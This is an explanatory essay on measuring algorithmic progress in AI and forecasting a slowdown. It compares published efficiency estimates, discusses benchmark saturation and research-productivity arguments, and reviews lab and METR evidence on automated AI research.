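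A forecaster has to know the rate quite precisely to notice a fall from 3x to 2x a year. But the error ranges of published estimates together run from about 1.1x to 300x a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The central estimates also differ widely, partly because researchers counted different models.

### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted standard collections of English text. They started from the formula that relates a model's error to its parameters N and training tokens D, and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data:

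effective N = N × exp(a(Y − Y0))

effective D = D × exp(b(Y − Y0))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. This model was chosen from about 90 versions because it predicted held-out results well. The compute needed for a fixed error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8x reduction per year, with a range of 1.8x to 5.3x.

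This sample mixes leaders with followers, covers only pre-training, and ends before developers began training models to reason at length. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the best methods also spent the most on compute, the calculation can attribute the effect of better methods to compute, or the reverse. Epoch AI cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

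Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, studied the leaders. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and few benchmarks stay useful for more than a year or two. They therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln(F) + b

The number k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute with the same methods, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

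To estimate k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data on only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives

exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The three families separately gave 4x, 5x and 20x, and the full range of uncertainty was 1x to 50x. Halving k would square the estimate, raising it from about 6x to 34x, because k is in the exponent. The estimate for the world's leading models therefore depends heavily on twelve models from one company. It also depends on how a leading model is defined. Progress rose to 9x when Ho and Denain's team followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, since a company can also build the most capable model by spending more on compute.

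A 2025 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, estimates how quickly the compute that followers need to match existing AI capabilities falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers about 80 models from 2023 to 2025 and measures capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores on the index, it tracks the least compute that had been enough to reach that score so far and fits a line to the decline. The median line implied a 16x reduction per year, and a weighted average implied 57x.

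The slopes in MIRI's full post range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The steepest line covers only seven months and starts with Grok 3, on which xAI had used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model in the same range that had probably needed far less compute, though nobody had discovered a tenfold algorithmic improvement in that week. Leaving this line out of the nine in the weighted average cuts the average from 57x to about 25x. The median is less sensitive to such cases and is still far above 3x.

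| Estimate | Whose progress | Yearly fall in compute | Time until a hundredth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | All published models, pre-training only | 2.8x | 4.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leaders in capability | 6x | 2.6 years |
| MIRI, median | Followers | 16x | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | Followers | 57x | 1.1 years |

### Leaders and followers

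Developers who match an existing capability know that it is possible and can train on the output of a stronger model. The first developer to reach it has neither advantage. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 percent of the capability of the larger model it learned from and was trained with 3 percent of the compute. Counting this as a thirtyfold advance for the whole field would overstate the leaders' progress, because somebody had to train the larger model first.

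Part of the followers' gain also comes from shifting compute from training to answering questions. Reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, and MIRI's figures leave that compute out. Counting it would make recent progress look slower, though MIRI's researcher thinks the cost per task is usually small enough to ignore when the concern is catastrophic misuse. It would matter much more in forecasting the cost of everyday AI services.

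Leaders and followers can slow down at different times. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps from 4 to 14 months. If American developers stopped improving their models, Chinese developers could continue at their usual pace for about seven months before catching up, so a forecaster with only Chinese data would see the slowdown late. If leaders instead kept their methods secret and stopped others from training on their models' output, followers would slow down while the leaders carried on, and the same forecaster could mistake this for a general slowdown.

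Estimates of algorithmic progress can agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists three figures of roughly 3x to 4x a year: a pre-training estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure based on the falling price of using open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The first concerns training a model and the third concerns running one, so their similarity doesn't confirm either.

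### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to identify the inventions responsible for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 estimate implied between 2012 and 2023.

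Researchers removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, but the gain from all the changes together was only 7.9x because some overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes with two designs, the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, and the older LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers extended the curves to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, which was far below the largest budgets, and attributed a 352-fold efficiency gain to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. They attributed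 a further factor of 3.7 to a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text, and 2.6 to everything else. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year.

So a single invention can look like years of steady progress. Suppose that the advantage of a new design grows with training compute to the power 0.35. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the measured gain over the old design grows by

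4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.64

or 64 percent a year, although nobody has invented anything since. If growth in compute slowed to twofold, measured progress would drop to 27 percent, and if compute stopped growing, it would drop to zero. A forecaster could mistake a shortage of chips for a shortage of ideas.

The estimated rate of progress depends just as much on the choice of older model. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large modern models with LSTMs and found progress of about 63 percent a year. When they compared the same models with ordinary Transformers, the modern models had a constant twofold advantage, so the estimated rate of progress was zero.

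*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how limited compute could reduce the gains from AI taking over AI research. In the usual model, capability equals algorithmic quality times compute, so better algorithms can raise capability without limit. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so a sudden leap in research yields little until developers build more data centres. Limited compute could also cause researchers to miss good ideas, because a method that helps only in large models may look useless in a small experiment.

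The evidence for this is only suggestive. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that they extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as Transformers. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, so scale alone can't explain the improvement. It thinks better data is a likelier cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, likewise found that improvements in open datasets since 2019 had contributed more than improvements in model design.

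### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known argument for an eventual slowdown comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb split progress into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity had fallen in nearly every field it examined. Doubling the density of a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, a fall in productivity of about 7 percent a year. For crops, the paper compared growth in the yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat with spending on research, and found that productivity fell by about 5 percent a year.

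Neither result shows that progress has peaked. Chip density kept doubling about every two years for four decades because companies hired more researchers. If research productivity falls 7 percent a year, research effort has to double roughly every ten years to keep growth steady. By the same argument, AI progress would slow only when research effort stops growing fast enough to make up for harder problems. A forecaster would therefore need to know how fast research effort is growing and how fast the problems are getting harder. AI companies' spending on experiments has lately grown far faster than 7 percent a year.

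Critics also object that a new line of work can replace an old one before the old one's decline slows overall progress. Suppose a new method brings a 4x gain in its first year, 2x in its second and 1.4x in its third. Anyone who followed that method alone would forecast a slowdown. But if an equally good successor arrived every two years and built on what came before, the field's annual gain would alternate between 4x and 2x indefinitely.

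To address this objection, Bloom and his co-authors also examined individual firms and the whole American economy, where new products should show up. Research productivity had fallen in both, so it is unwise to assume that new lines will always arrive in time. But a forecaster can't use an economy-wide average to predict whether the next new line in AI is two years away or twenty.

Computer science offers a closer comparison. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, traced families of algorithms, each solving one kind of problem. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34 percent of the existing ones, and both figures fell in later decades. Some algorithms were already as fast as mathematics allows. An earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, also suggests that researchers may have moved to approximate algorithms, which give a nearly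 correct answer much sooner. If so, part of the decline would reflect that move, because the count included only exact algorithms.

### Plateaus in public test results

Language models went through such a change in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. The table lists some of the scores Epoch AI has published.

| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | Score |
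|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |

The top score hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4, and a forecaster in February 2024 could reasonably have announced a plateau, although each score is uncertain by several points and the data could not have ruled out moderate progress. Models without reasoning later improved by about 6 points a year, while the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Extending the slower trend from GPT-4.5 would have given a forecast of about 145 for June 2026, which is about 17 points too low.

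The index covers the leading public models well, but it measures capability, which rises with compute as well as with algorithmic progress. To separate the two, a forecaster has to know how much compute each developer used, and the leading companies no longer publish that. A flat index could therefore mean fewer new ideas, slower growth in compute, or better ideas that companies used to make models cheaper instead of stronger.

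Single benchmarks are much worse guides, because nobody can score above 100 percent. In Ho and Denain's model, a score depends on the gap between capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where α sets how quickly the score rises. This is the same S-shaped curve that forecasters fitted to cumulative oil output. With α equal to 1 and capability rising by exactly one unit a year, the results are as follows.

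| Year | Capability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 3 points |

The yearly gain in benchmark score follows Hubbert's bell curve and is already far past its peak, even though underlying progress has been steady. Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key keep the highest possible score below 100 percent, so scores level off even earlier and falsely suggest that progress has slowed.

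Researchers respond by writing harder benchmarks, which can mislead in the other direction. Models at first score near zero on a very hard test, so years of real progress may not show up in their scores. Developers may also train models for popular tests, so that scores rise faster than usefulness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, on which models struggled to learn from experience. That is evidence of a weakness in one skill, but other skills could still be improving quickly.

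Combining benchmarks reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Ho and colleagues looked for changes of pace in their data and found that capability rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. When they ran the same procedure on simulated data in which the pace never changed, it still detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. They didn't test it on slowdowns, but an apparent slowdown over a few months deserves the same caution.

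### Evidence from inside the laboratories

AI companies can see things that public benchmarks miss, including their unreleased models and the research their own systems do. If AI is taking over much of that research, algorithmic progress could speed up just as the gains from older methods run out.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used several such measures, including internal tests of research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who use its models. METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems, reviewed the report and concluded that it didn't adequately support its case on automated research. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions poorly. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research considerably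 before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report depended substantially on evidence Anthropic hadn't published, so outsiders can't easily settle the matter.

Counts of code are more objective than surveys, but they measure an input to research. After Anthropic published figures on its engineers' output in the second quarter of 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that research had probably sped up by much less than coding had. When code is easier to write, engineers may try many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

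A simple bound shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that researchers spend half their time coding, that the other half can't be shortened, and that both are necessary. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, research speeds up by

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

Even free, instant code could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. The limit would be higher if researchers can replace careful thought with many quick experiments. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

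METR returned to the question in November 2026 with an assessment of Anthropic alone. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, and a significant risk of even faster acceleration. METR described its estimate as subjective and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. Anthropic had also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The assessment is strong evidence against an imminent slowdown at Anthropic only as far as readers trust METR's judgment, and it doesn't cover companies with less compute or weaker models.

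METR and Anthropic also measured recent progress on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. METR found a higher rate, mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Progress can therefore appear to slow in the public record just because companies wait longer before releasing models. If capability rises by 14 points a year and the delay before release grows by three months over that year, the public index will rise by only 10.5 points.
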